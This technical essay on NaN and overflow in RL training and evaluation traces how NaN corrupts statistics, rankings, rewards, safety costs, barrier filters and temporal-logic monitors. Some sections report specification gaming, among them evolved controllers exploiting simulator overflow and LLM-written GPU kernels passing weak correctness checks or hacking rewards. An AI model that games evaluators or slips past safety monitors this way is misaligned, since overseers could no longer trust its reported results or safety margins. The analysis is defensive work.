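NaN can also spread without any weight update. Many programs normalise each entry of the observation with a running mean and variance. Digideep, a reinforcement-learning library, uses the common method of adding a correction to the old mean, so once the mean becomes NaN, it stays NaN. All environments share these statistics, so a NaN in one robot's knee angle makes the normalised knee angle NaN for every robot. Stable-Baselines3 updates the statistics before it normalises the observations, so the NaN reaches every environment in the same step.

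Finite outliers do lasting harm here too. Suppose the statistics for a joint cover 100 million samples with a spread of about 1, and a blow-up then adds one value of 10^10, the most that MuJoCo's checks allow. The variance rises to about 10^12. Ordinary readings then differ by only about a millionth after normalisation, so they give the policy almost no information about that joint. Ten billion samples later, the standard deviation would still be about 100,000. Clipping the normalised observation doesn't prevent this, because the raw value has already entered the statistics.

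Reward normalisation has the same weakness. Gymnasium's wrapper keeps a discounted total for each environment, computes a shared variance from these totals, and divides every environment's reward by the square root of that variance. In most modes, it multiplies the total by `1 - terminated` at the end of an episode, which leaves a NaN in place. An explicit `reset()` sets the totals to zero but leaves the variance unchanged. Stable-Baselines3 clears each total by assignment at the end of the episode, which removes the NaN, but its variance stays corrupted too. It can also save the statistics to a file, so a team could load an uncorrupted policy with NaN statistics and get NaN actions from the first step.

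ProtoMotions, a training library from NVIDIA, can keep a running mean and standard deviation of the advantages. Any program that does this needs to check the advantages for infinity and NaN before updating these statistics, or one batch with an invalid value will corrupt all the later ones.

### What users see

Users usually report the crash described on mjlab's troubleshooting page, which happens when the policy draws a random action. PyTorch raises an error saying that "normal expects all elements of std >= 0.0" or that the mean of the distribution contains invalid values. The pattern of bad rows can help identify the source.

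mitsu3291 (2024), in *[Bug Report] actor's std becomes "nan" during PPO training*, found one row of NaN standard deviations among ordinary ones while training with 3,600 environments. NaN weights would have made every row NaN, so the weights must still have been valid, and the likely source is an invalid observation. In *PPO Training Error*, a post on the Ray library's forum, every visible row is NaN, which is what corrupted weights or shared statistics would produce.

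Such failures can be very rare per sample. *Isaac Gym error during training quadruped robot* describes an error that appeared at random, usually around iteration 2,000, with 24,576 rows in the minibatch. If there were four minibatches per batch, the run had processed about 200 million samples by then. Adding environments makes the failure happen sooner. In *RuntimeError*, on NVIDIA's forum, one user reports that training quit before five epochs when there were more environments.

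Checking the observations for NaNs isn't always enough to prevent a crash. In *Trying to port Jetbot RL RuntimeError*, an adviser suggests inspecting the policy's inputs, since the error is most common when they contain NaNs. Another user had already added safeguards to the observations, the actions and the end-of-episode test, but still often got the error. A NaN that started in the reward or the gradient would get past all three safeguards.

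It can also be hard to tell whether the physics engine or the policy failed first. The user in *Policy returning NaN weights and NaN biases* first noticed that repeated large actions made the physics engine return NaN joint states. All environments eventually returned a reward of 0.0, and a restored checkpoint contained mostly NaN weights. But when the user made the program stop at the first NaN, the policy's action was invalid, and the user traced the problem back through Adam to the gradient computation. Training failed after more than 50 million time steps with one set of learning parameters and after 30,000 with another. This suggests runaway gradients, at least in the later runs, though very large rewards could have contributed.

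Two other readings of the evidence are worth ruling out:

- The standard deviation may simply have gone negative. A user in *[Bug Report] Unitree Go2 Training Script Error on Rough Env* cured the crash by forcing it to be positive.
- A NaN in the stored data may be deliberate. PyTorch's TorchRL library has an Isaac Lab mode that marks the last observation of an episode with NaN. If the critic evaluates that observation, the learner has to discard the result with `where`, not with the factor (1 − d_t).

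### Where rankings put NaN

Evolutionary algorithms, the cross-entropy method and many planners don't differentiate anything. They try a set of candidates, keep the best and generate new ones near them, so all they need is an order. NaN has no place in the order of numbers, but a sorting function has to put it somewhere. For the scores s = [3, NaN, 8, 5, 1], where higher is better, the choice of the best candidate depends on the code:

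| Code | Score of the chosen candidate |
|---|---|
| `argmax(s)` in NumPy, PyTorch and JAX | NaN |
| `argsort(s)[-1]` in NumPy, PyTorch and JAX | NaN |
| `argsort(-s)[0]` in NumPy, PyTorch and JAX | 8 |
| `torch.sort(s, descending=True)`, first entry | NaN |
| `torch.topk(s, 1)` | NaN |
| `jax.lax.top_k(s, 1)` | NaN, if its sign bit is 0 |
| `sorted(s, reverse=True)[0]` in plain Python | 3 |
| `np.nanargmax(s)` | 8 |

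The array libraries sort NaN to the end, as if it were larger than infinity. Taking the last entry of an ascending sort therefore selects NaN, while negating the scores and taking the first entry avoids it. JAX's `top_k` can also take account of a NaN's sign bit, which has no numerical meaning but flips when the scores are negated. Plain Python can return a list containing NaN unsorted, with a valid score of 3 ranked ahead of 8, because every less-than comparison with NaN is false and the sorting routine may find no pair out of order.

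In the cross-entropy method, a NaN ranked as the best score pulls the search towards the candidate that produced it. The method draws candidates from a normal distribution, selects the best few (the elites), moves the distribution to fit them, and repeats. Suppose the five candidates above were motor torques of 10, 90, 40, 30 and 20. The two best valid ones are 40 and 30, so the next round should centre on 35. PyTorch's `topk` ranks the NaN first, so the elites are 90 and 40 and the new centre is 65. Only the score is NaN, so the mean torque is still a valid number, and the search moves towards the torque that broke the simulation. More candidates then produce NaN scores in the next round and take more of the elite places.

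OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, includes a planner of this type with a limit on predicted cost. It first selects the candidates with `cost <= limit`, which correctly rejects NaN. If too few pass, it ranks all candidates by `-cost` with `topk`. Unless an earlier step removes it, a NaN cost comes first in this ranking, ahead of the valid plan with the lowest cost. Calling `topk` on `cost` with `largest=False` would have put NaN last.

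A planner can mask the scores before it ranks them, but zero is as risky here as it is in a reward. Minus infinity is a better choice:

```
s = where(isfinite(s), s, -inf)
```

This also removes a score of plus infinity. The planner still has to check that enough valid candidates remain, because otherwise `topk` will fill the elite set with failed ones.

NaN can also break some gradient-free searches. Some planners average all candidates with weights proportional to exp(score), so one NaN score makes the sum of the weights NaN, and therefore the whole plan NaN. Evolution strategies that use raw scores also break, but those that first convert scores to ranks give the NaN an ordinary rank, possibly the highest.

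An unmasked NaN usually destroys a learner that averages scores, and the learner gets no information about how to cause another. An optimizer can select for blow-ups only if the value substituted for a NaN exceeds the rewards from valid states, the invalid state produces a huge finite score, or the ranking puts NaN first.

### Skipping the update

A common defence is to skip the update when the loss isn't finite. Kempner Institute's *NaN detection* documents this for a general model-training toolkit. The program skips an update by setting the gradients to zero, leaving the weights unchanged and continuing with the next batch. It stops the run after ten invalid losses in a row. When training is spread over several processors, they must all skip the same update, or their copies of the model would diverge.

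The toolkit's training loop doesn't check the gradients, on the grounds that a NaN gradient typically shows up as a NaN loss one step later. That is true but too late for the weights. The `where` fault in the previous section gives exactly this combination, a finite loss with a NaN gradient. PyTorch's clipping function returns the norm it has computed, so testing both costs little:

```
loss.backward()
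norm = clip_grad_norm_(params, 0.5)
if isfinite(loss) and isfinite(norm):
    optimizer.step()
```

This protects the weights and Adam's averages, but not the running statistics, which the program updated while it was collecting the data.

Throwing away every batch that contains a NaN also discards the evidence against the behaviour that caused it. Suppose a robot runs faster by kicking the ground harder, and a few of the hardest kicks blow up the simulation. Training reinforces hard kicks in the batches where they go well, but the program throws away the batches where the simulation blows up. The policy gets no correction and may drift towards harder kicks and more frequent blow-ups.

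A limit on consecutive failures can miss frequent skipped updates. If one sample in a million is invalid, about 9 per cent of the 98,304-sample batches contain one, and ten such batches practically never occur in a row. At one in 100,000, the program skips 63 per cent of its updates but still takes nearly 300 updates on average to reach ten consecutive skips. The total number of skips, which the Kempner Institute's detector also records, is the better figure to watch.

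Replacing the invalid reward before computing the advantages preserves the evidence. If the task ends the episode at the invalid step and gives that step a fixed low reward, like the −20 in the repaired example, the other 4,095 robots' data remain usable and the harmful kick gets a negative advantage. A skipped update is then a sign that something got past the task's own checks. If the run has already failed, the Kempner Institute advises against resuming from the latest checkpoint, because it probably contains whatever led to the NaNs.

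## When causing a blow-up pays, and the documented cases

Whether a blow-up is worth causing depends mostly on the positive rewards the agent loses, or the negative rewards it avoids, when the valid part of the episode ends.

### A task that charges for time

In this constructed example, a robot has to reach a door, and the reward is −1 at every step until it arrives. A competent run takes 300 steps and scores −300. If the simulation blows up after ten valid steps, the run scores −10, whether the code replaces every later NaN reward with zero or a fail-closed check ends the episode at once.

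The table compares this task with one that pays 1 per step for staying upright, up to a limit of 300 steps:

| Run | Reaching the door, −1 per step | Staying upright, +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, 300 steps | −300 | 300 |
| Blow-up after 10 steps, episode ends | −10 | 10 |
| Blow-up after 10 steps, later rewards masked with 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Blow-up after 10 steps, episode ends with a penalty of 300 | −310 | −290 |

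Ending the episode after a blow-up deters the upright robot from causing one, because it would lose 290 points of future bonus. But it encourages the robot looking for the door, which would avoid 290 points of future penalties. A correct termination check can therefore still leave a robot with a reason to break the simulator.

The gain from a blow-up is largest early in training. An untrained policy that never finds the door in a 1,000-step episode scores −1,000, so a blow-up after ten steps improves its score by 990. A bonus for success removes this incentive only once the robot succeeds often enough. If reaching the door adds 500 to the score and every attempt subtracts 300, a policy with success rate p averages 500p − 300, which exceeds the blow-up's −10 only if p is above 0.58. Below that rate the blow-up scores higher, and a policy that settles on it gets no more practice at finding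 the door.

A penalty for invalid states must exceed the total of the penalties the robot avoids by blowing up the simulation. Here it must exceed 290 to make the competent run better than a blow-up, and 990 to make even the beginner's run better. Discounting lowers these thresholds. With γ = 0.99, the penalties for the 290 remaining steps total about 94.6 when discounted to the moment of the blow-up, and even those for an endless run total only 100, the sum of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on.

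By this standard, the repaired reward for the track robot in the section on reward code is too lenient. Its −20 for an invalid state is worse than any single valid step, but a robot stuck too far from the flag loses 3.90 per step. Over six steps it loses 23.4, so ending the episode with a loss of 20 is already better. Subtracting 20 for every step left before the time limit would close this gap.

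If the blow-up is recorded as truncation instead, many learning algorithms add the critic's prediction of what the robot would have earned had it continued. If the critic predicts accurately from the last valid state, the blow-up in the door task scores about −10 − 290 = −300, and the incentive disappears. But the same rule gives the upright robot 10 + 290 = 300, which removes the deterrent. Termination with a large enough penalty works for both tasks.

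### Credit for an automatic reset

An automatic reset can also directly increase the agent's reward. In another constructed example, a robot is at x = −10 metres when the simulation blows up, and the engine resets it to x = 0 within one control step of 0.05 seconds. Code that computes speed from the change in position then gives 10 / 0.05 = 200 m/s. If the reward is forward speed, this one step earns as much as ten seconds of walking at 1 m/s.

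Whether the agent gains from the reset depends on how it reached −10. If it walked there from 0, the reset only returns the points it lost on the way. At −1 m/s, for example, the walk takes 200 control steps and loses 200 points. The velocities in an episode sum to (final position − starting position) / 0.05, whatever happens in between.

Two ordinary design choices turn the refund into a profit:

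- **A different starting point.** If the task starts the robot at −10 but the engine's reference pose is at 0, a blow-up in the first step earns 200 points for nothing.
- **No charge for moving backwards.** If the reward is `max(0, speed)`, a blow-up that throws the robot 10 metres back costs nothing, and the reset pays 200. A robot that could repeat this every 20 steps would average 10 points per step, ten times as much as the walker.

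A cap of 2 m/s on the rewarded speed would cut the payment from 200 to 2.

The incentive to cause a blow-up has no effect until the agent encounters one. If random exploration blows up one episode in 1,000, a batch of 4,096 parallel robots will contain about four examples. The agent's actions must also affect how likely a blow-up is. If blow-ups happen regardless of what the robot does, they add noise to the scores, but training has no behaviour to reinforce.

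### The aircraft that stopped without any force

The best-known case of an optimizer benefiting from overflow appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). The paper collects 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, about programs and simulated creatures that surprised the people evolving them. One is about aircraft-braking software that Robert Feldt, a co-author, tried to evolve in 1997.

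In the experiment reported in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), a landing aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer controls the braking pressure on the drums. Genetic programming produces the control software by starting with random programs, keeping the ones that score best, and recombining and altering them. The evolved controller runs once for every 10 metres of cable and sets the pressure for the next 10.

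Feldt scored each controller with a simulator he had ported from C to Java. It simulated aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kg landing at 30 to 100 m/s. The controller had to stop each aircraft within 335 metres without putting more than 360 kN on the cable or more than 2.8 g on the pilot. A limit on the hook force protected the aircraft's structure. Each violation added a penalty, so a perfect controller scored zero.

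Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, it produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and turned to the simulator. The controllers were applying so much force that the calculation overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so controllers that would have been about the worst possible on a real runway received perfect scores.

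Of the requirements in the scoring rules, only the stopping distance could have exposed the fault. The limits on the cable, the hook and the pilot are all upper limits, so a reading of zero satisfies them, but an aircraft with no force on it would roll past 335 metres. The false zero must therefore have entered the scores without cancelling all of the braking.

Checking the stopping distance and maximum force together would have revealed the contradiction. The heaviest load in the specification is an aircraft with 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy. Stopping it within 335 metres takes an average force of at least 263 kN, ignoring air resistance and rolling friction, so a simulator can't correctly report both a complete stop and a maximum force of zero.

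Selection explains how the fault could spread so quickly. Feldt's 1999 paper on the same system, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, lists a population of 1,000 programs and tournaments of five, in which the best of five randomly drawn programs becomes a parent. If recombination and mutation changed nothing, the descendants of one program with a perfect score would make up about 12 per cent of the population after three generations and 96 per cent after five. Random programs can also produce absurd numbers from the start, so the search didn't have to work through steadily worse forces to reach the overflow.

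Later, genuine scores show why near-perfect scores within a few generations were a good reason for suspicion. In the 1998 experiment, each run lasted 200 generations, and the best of 80 controllers still failed 392 of 10,000 test cases. The average controller failed about 1,300. Feldt (2002), in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work, concludes that the task was too hard for the algorithm.

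There is less evidence for the overflow than for the setting. Neither the 1998 paper nor the 1999 paper mentions it, and the 2018 account appeared about two decades after the event. That account places the system on an aircraft carrier, whereas Feldt's papers describe a runway. But the 2018 collection is based on first-hand accounts, and Feldt helped write it. An overflow probably did produce false perfect scores, but the exact mechanism is uncertain.

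Feldt gave a general warning in 1998 that the evaluation environment has to be free from errors because it is "a single point of failure". The warning matters especially for his project, which aimed to produce several different controllers and let them vote, so that two good ones could overrule a bad one. If they had all learned from the same faulty force calculation, they could have agreed on the same dangerous braking.

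In the 1999 paper, none of 400 evolved controllers exceeded the cable limit, and Feldt suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might do. That may well be right, since two drums share the load. But a calculation that returned zero for excessive forces would also report no violations, so such a fault is hard to see from the scores. Feeding an excessive force into the simulator would distinguish the two explanations.

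### How an overflow could have become zero

Lehman and colleagues say the false reading occurred because numbers too large to store "roll-over" to zero. But floating-point numbers overflow to infinity, and an infinite force would have exceeded every limit, so something else must have turned the large value into zero.

The following routes are reconstructions based on how Java works. No published code shows which of them, if any, the simulator contained.

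| Possible route | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A product of 32-bit integers wraps around | `65536 * 65536` | 0 |
| The code converts NaN to an integer | `(int) Double.NaN` | 0 |
| The overflowed value is in a denominator | `1000.0 / inf` | 0 |
| A hand-written running maximum starts at 0 | `if (f > max) max = f;` with every f NaN | 0 |

The first route fits the phrase "roll-over" best, but an integer product wraps to exactly zero only for certain inputs. For example, 50,000 × 50,000 gives about −1.8 billion in 32-bit arithmetic. A negative force would also have stayed below the upper limits, but it would not match the description of a zero force.

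The second and fourth routes need a NaN, which an infinity could produce one operation later. Converting infinity itself to an integer would not work, because Java returns the largest integer, about 2.1 billion. The fourth route fits how Feldt scored a run, by taking the maximum cable force, hook force and deceleration from a record of the braking, but this is only circumstantial evidence. Java's own `Math.max` would have returned NaN, though a test of the form `force > limit` would still have found no violation.

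The controllers could have produced numbers large enough to overflow. They could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and in some of the published runs they could also use an exponential function. In 64-bit arithmetic, exp(exp(x)) overflows for any x above about 6.57. In 32-bit arithmetic, multiplying together 20 inputs that each equal 100 is enough. That needs a program of only 39 elements, and the published controllers had about 100 elements on average.

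For the large experiments in his thesis, Feldt used a tool called Toba to translate the Java code into C for speed. Java defines the result of converting NaN to an integer, but C does not, so if the earlier runs also used Toba, the zero could have depended on the translated code and the machine it ran on.

### Energy from finite errors

Other optimizers have exploited a simulator's numerical errors without causing overflow. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim as fast as possible. The first version of the simulator used a simple Euler method, which was accurate enough for slow movements. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly. The integration errors added up, giving the creatures free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

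The spring from the section on blow-ups shows why fast, small movements would do this. If Sims's method was the explicit one, the error grew with hω, the time step multiplied by the frequency of the movement. At hω = 0.1, an undamped spring's swing grows by 0.5 per cent per step, which drag from the water could easily hide. At hω = 0.5, when the movement is five times as fast, the swing grows by 12 per cent per step. A swimmer would then do best by gaining energy from the error without letting its movements grow so fast that the simulation fails.

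In later work by Cheney and colleagues on soft robots, the robot's body design affected the simulator's accuracy. To save computing time, the simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots of only a few cells. With the larger time step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact, and the force that pushed them out made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum robot size and changed the time-step calculation.

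These cases are stronger evidence of learned exploitation than a crash would be, because selection kept and refined the behaviour over many generations. A test for NaN or infinity could have missed the behaviour, since every position and velocity may have been finite.

A third anecdote in the collection comes from a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player could choose extremely distant squares because its outputs went through an exponential function. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant move, ran out of memory and forfeited. The scoring had the same weakness as the door task, because a software failure counted in the player's favour, although no arithmetic overflowed here.

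A counter that rolls over can also turn a success into a penalty. Go-Explore, an algorithm by Ecoffet and colleagues for games in which rewards are rare, scored so high in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge that the score rolled over at one million. The software treated the drop as a large negative reward. For example, adding 400 points to a score of 999,900 would leave 300 on the counter, and a reward equal to the change in score would be −999,600. A learner would have good reason to avoid this, whereas in Feldt's case the excessive value brought a perfect score.

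### Program-writing AI and numerical checkers

Language models now write and improve programs in the same kind of loop that Feldt used, where an automatic evaluator scores each attempt. GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics processors, are a common target. The evaluator runs the new kernel on test inputs, compares its output with a reference program's, and then measures its speed. If the comparison fails to catch wrong output, an incorrect kernel can score well because it is fast.

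At least one kernel that passed such a check has returned NaN. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes an AI-written kernel for RMSNorm, which divides a list of numbers by the square root of their mean square. The kernel returned NaN for a finite input of one million. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for such kernels, had accepted it under both its original tolerance and a stricter later one.

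KernelBench compares outputs with PyTorch's `allclose`, which rejects a NaN in the new output if the reference output is a number. But its original check runs only five trials with random inputs, and the kernel evidently returned no NaN in those. The NaN may come from a conversion to the 16-bit format, whose largest number is 65,504. One million would become infinity in that format, and dividing infinity by an infinite root mean square gives NaN.

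A team that writes its own comparison can easily do worse than `allclose`. In these constructed checks, r is a finite reference value and c is the value from the new program:

| Check | c = NaN | c = inf |
|---|---|---|
| accept if `abs(r - c) <= atol + rtol * abs(c)` | rejects | accepts |
| reject if `abs(r - c) > atol + rtol * abs(c)` | accepts | accepts |
| accept if `abs(r - c) <= atol + rtol * abs(r)` | rejects | rejects |
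| `torch.allclose(r, c)` | rejects | rejects |

In the first two checks, an infinite output also makes the permitted error infinite, so a program that returned infinity for every input would pass both and probably run very fast.

A GPU kernel can also pass a correctness check by returning only zeros. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) points out that KernelBench's 32-bit check allows an absolute error of 0.0001. The largest correct output in one of its softmax problems is about 0.000004, so an output of all zeros passes. On that problem, the check would also accept a kernel that computed NaN and then replaced it with zero.

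Larger surveys of cheating by kernel-writing agents mostly describe other methods. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that its developers rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent, for exploits such as replacing the timing functions or returning stored answers. None of the seven types it names involves NaN or infinity. The most common, with 259 kernels, is computing in lower precision than the task requires and converting the result back. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers also makes overflow far more likely, but tests that use only moderate inputs won't reveal this.

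*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to reward the model for its kernels. The model's reported hacks include calling the existing routine instead of writing a new one, and running a kernel but ignoring its result. These tricks are simpler than finding an input that overflows, which may be one reason NaN is rare in these reports.

Test data can also create shortcuts. *Omokage* (2026) asked agents to speed up a program that finds the shortest paths through a network. So many connections in the test network had a length of zero that every shortest path was zero too, and four models exploited this. *Omokage* then switched to measured internet delays. Its tests also reproduced 56 reported bugs among 67 solutions that had already passed, so hidden defects in accepted kernels are not unusual.

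*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the 2018 collection, includes Alex Novikov's account of similar failures in FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical programs by having a language model write candidates. Some candidates returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected real ones. Others returned vectors whose entries were all the same, which triggered special cases in the reward function. The standard deviation of such a vector is zero, so dividing by it could give 0/0, but Novikov doesn't say whether the special cases involved NaN.

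### How strong the record is

| Case | Faulty quantity | Effect on the score | Learned exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldt's aircraft brakes | Overflowed force, read as zero | Perfect score | Yes, through selection |
| Sims's swimmers | Finite energy from integration error | Higher speed | Yes, through selection |
| Cheney's soft robots | Finite force from a large time step | Faster movement | Yes, through selection |
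| Montezuma's Revenge | Score rolled over at one million | Large negative reward | No |
| RMSNorm kernel | NaN from a finite input | Passed the check | Not shown |

Of these cases, only the RMSNorm kernel is known to involve NaN, and there is no evidence that a model learned to produce it to raise its score. Feldt's case is the only one in which an optimizer gained from an arithmetic overflow, and NaN may or may not have been an intermediate step. No documented case therefore shows an agent learning to cause NaN, and the claim that agents can do so is inferred from similar cases and from calculations of when a blow-up would raise the reward.

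The lack of examples is weak evidence that agents don't exploit NaN or overflow. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually treat such surprises as obstacles, fix the bug and publish nothing. A collection of the most striking anecdotes also can't show how common exploitation is. A NaN tends to crash the program or ruin the policy before any exploit can develop, as the previous section explained. The newer collection by Dharna and colleagues describes agents that used MuJoCo's contact physics to push a ramp through a wall, but none of its accounts of exploited rewards, simulators and evaluators mentions NaN or overflow.

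The user reports of NaN crashes in the previous section don't count as documented cases of a blow-up that paid, because none of them shows that the NaN raised the agent's score. The all-zero kernels appeared in ordinary samples from a language model, without any training that rewarded them, so output that exploits a loophole doesn't necessarily reflect an intention to exploit it.

To distinguish exploitation from accident, a developer can continue training two copies of the policy from the same checkpoint, one with the original score and one in which an invalid state always scores lower than any valid way of finishing the episode. The developer then compares the number of invalid states per million steps. If the blow-ups become rare only in the second copy, the original score was sustaining them. If they continue at the same rate in both, the cause is more likely to be the physics or the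 learning code, or the policy has no way of avoiding them. A rising count during ordinary training isn't enough to show exploitation, because accidental instability may also become more frequent as a robot learns to move faster.

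## Checking safety constraints, monitors and proofs

Safety requirements usually have code separate from the reward. This code may penalize the agent during training, override an action at run time, or score a recorded run afterwards. A proof may also cover all possible runs in advance. All of these rely on comparisons, minimums or assumptions about the range of a number, so a NaN or an infinity can defeat them too.

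### Costs that a NaN avoids

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward while keeping a second total, the safety cost, below a limit. The safety cost is typically the number of steps at which a predicate such as `distance < 0.3` is true, where `distance` is the gap in metres between the robot and a person. If `distance` is NaN, the comparison is false and the step adds nothing to the safety cost.

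Many of these algorithms turn the limit into a price. They train the agent on its reward minus λ times its cost, and adjust the penalty weight λ after each batch:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the average cost per episode, d is the limit and η is a step size. The weight rises while C exceeds d and falls while C is below d.

Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.02, and an unsafe policy spends 40 steps of every valid episode too close to the person. With a working simulator, λ rises by 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 per batch. If the simulation breaks at the start of half the episodes, the average cost drops to 20 and λ falls by 0.1 per batch. If λ starts at 1, it reaches zero after ten batches, and the policy can then spend 40 steps too close to the person without penalty. Here, λ starts to fall once more than 37.5 per cent of episodes are broken.

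If the cost itself is NaN at even one step, the average C becomes NaN. In Python, `max(0, nan)` returns 0, so clipping the penalty weight λ this way sets it to 0. If the arguments are reversed, λ becomes NaN and stays NaN.

Safety-Gymnasium is a common set of tasks for this kind of training. In level 1 of its Goal task, according to Safety-Gymnasium, a robot has to reach a target while avoiding hazards, and the scene also contains a vase that doesn't count towards the cost. The version of these tasks in OmniSafe gives a hazard a size of 0.2. A programmer could charge for entering such a hazard in at least three ways:

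```
cost = 1.0 if dist <= 0.2 else 0.0      # NaN costs 0
cost = 0.0 if dist > 0.2 else 1.0       # NaN costs 1
cost = (dist <= 0.2) * (0.2 - dist)     # NaN costs NaN
```

The first line is the most natural of the three and the only one that assigns zero cost to NaN. The second follows the fail-closed rule for NaN but still assigns zero cost to an infinite distance. A user can test an installed version by setting the robot's position to NaN and calling the cost function directly, before MuJoCo's automatic reset can remove the NaN.

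A cost of 1 for an invalid step isn't enough if the episode then ends, because the episode's total cost would be 1 instead of 40. Training code can add the cost for every step left before the time limit, as with the reward penalties in the previous section. Evaluations are more informative if they report invalid episodes separately. If 1,000 test episodes include 20 with a recorded violation and another 200 that became invalid without one, the share of unsafe episodes could be from 2 to 22 per cent.

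### Filters that overrule an action

A run-time safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes actions that would lead to danger. Many filters use a barrier function h(x), which is zero or positive if the state x is safe and negative if it isn't. For a robot at distance d from a wall, driving towards it at speed v with a maximum braking deceleration b, one choice is

h = d − v²/(2b).

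This is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. A simple filter brakes either if `h < 0` or if `not (h >= 0)`. With b = 2 m/s², the two tests give these results:

| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | h | `h < 0` | `not (h >= 0)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | drives on | drives on |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | brakes | brakes |
| 3 | inf | −inf | brakes | brakes |
| NaN | 2 | NaN | drives on | brakes |
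| inf | inf | NaN | drives on | brakes |
| inf | 2 | inf | drives on | drives on |

As with termination checks, only testing for safety, rather than for a violation, catches the NaNs. The last case needs an upper limit, such as the length of the room.

Most barrier filters also adjust the action instead of just braking. They choose the action closest to the policy's that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh for a positive constant α, so the robot has to approach the edge of the safe region more and more slowly. Take a robot that sets its speed u towards the wall directly and has to stay half a metre away. Then h = d − 0.5 and dh/dt = −u, so the condition becomes u ≤ α(d − 0.5), and one line of code enforces it:

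```
u = min(u_policy, alpha * (d - 0.5))
```

With α = 2 per second and d = 1 metre, the filter reduces a requested speed of 3 m/s to 1 m/s. If d is NaN, Python's `min` returns its first argument, so the robot drives at the full 3 m/s.

With several motors and constraints, the filter has to solve a quadratic program at every step. This means finding the action with the smallest squared change that still meets a set of linear limits. Solvers do this by repeated improvement until some measure of error is small enough, and the way they test for this matters:

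```
while error > tol: improve()           # NaN: stops at once, as if solved
while not (error <= tol): improve()    # NaN: runs to the iteration limit
```

Users have received NaN from real solvers. In *Re*, a 2019 thread on the OSQP solver's mailing list, a user reports that OSQP returned the status "solved" with NaNs in the solution. The user later could not reproduce this in version 0.5. *Why does OSQP return NaN for convex QP* describes a problem with one variable and four constraints, for which version 0.6.2 returned either NaN or a wrong solution, depending on the tolerances. Both reports concern NaN in a solver's output, not its input, but the filter needs to check the answer in either case.

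Other solvers report the problem explicitly. HPIPM, a solver that the control library acados can use, has a separate status code for "NaN in solution detected", as FreyJo (2021) explains on the acados forum. In the log in *Stat residual is nan*, acados detects a NaN and stops with a failure status, but the user's program then starts another solve. OSQP's *Status values and errors* lists an error code for data that fail validation. These codes can protect the robot only if the calling program reads them.

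Infinity can be more dangerous than NaN here, because solvers conventionally treat an infinite bound as no bound at all. If the speed limit α(d − 0.5) overflows to plus infinity, the solver ignores the constraint, reports success and returns the policy's action unchanged. A filter therefore needs to check the limits it computed as well as the answer:

```
ok = (status == SOLVED and isfinite(limit).all()
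      and isfinite(u).all() and (A @ u <= limit + 1e-6).all())
```

If `ok` is false, the filter should send a fallback command, such as braking. The next section covers how to choose one.

### Robustness values that lose a NaN

Some requirements concern a whole run, such as "the distance always stays at or above 0.3 metres". Engineers often write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time. A monitor can then compute a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. The size of the value is the margin. For this requirement, it is the smallest margin over all time steps:

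ρ = min over t of (d_t − 0.3)

"And" also becomes a minimum, "or" and "eventually" become maximums, and "not" reverses the sign. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a library with a Python interface that computes robustness values.

Falsification uses these values to search for failures. An optimizer varies the simulation's inputs, such as the path of the person near the robot, and tries to push the robustness below zero. An input that makes the robustness negative is a counterexample.

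Here are two five-step runs with a NaN at step 3. Run B also violates the requirement at step 2.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in run A (m) | 1.5 | 0.8 | NaN | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Margin in run A | 1.2 | 0.5 | NaN | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Distance in run B (m) | 1.5 | 0.2 | NaN | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Margin in run B | 1.2 | −0.1 | NaN | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The robustness depends on how the code takes the minimum. In the two Python loops, `rho` starts at infinity and `m` is the margin at each step:

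| Code | Run A | Run B | Does `rho < 0` find run B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum that ignores NaN | 0.5 | −0.1 | yes |
| `rho = min(rho, m)` | 0.5 | −0.1 | yes |
| `rho = min(m, rho)` | 0.6 | 0.6 | no |
| A minimum that returns NaN | NaN | NaN | no |

All four versions let run A pass, although nobody knows how close the robot came to the person at step 3. The third version also erases a real violation, because the NaN replaces −0.1 and 0.6 then replaces the NaN. The fourth version at least leaves a NaN in the log, but a falsifier that only tests `rho < 0` reports no counterexample.

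A tool's programming language suggests which row applies to it. MATLAB's `min` ignores NaN by default, while the results of C++'s `std::min` and Python's `min` depend on the order of the arguments. Verimag's *Breach* describes a MATLAB toolbox for monitoring and falsification, and a related C++ library called STLRom. But any of these tools may have its own code for the minimum. Running the five-step traces through the installed version, with the NaN in each position in turn, would show which row applies.

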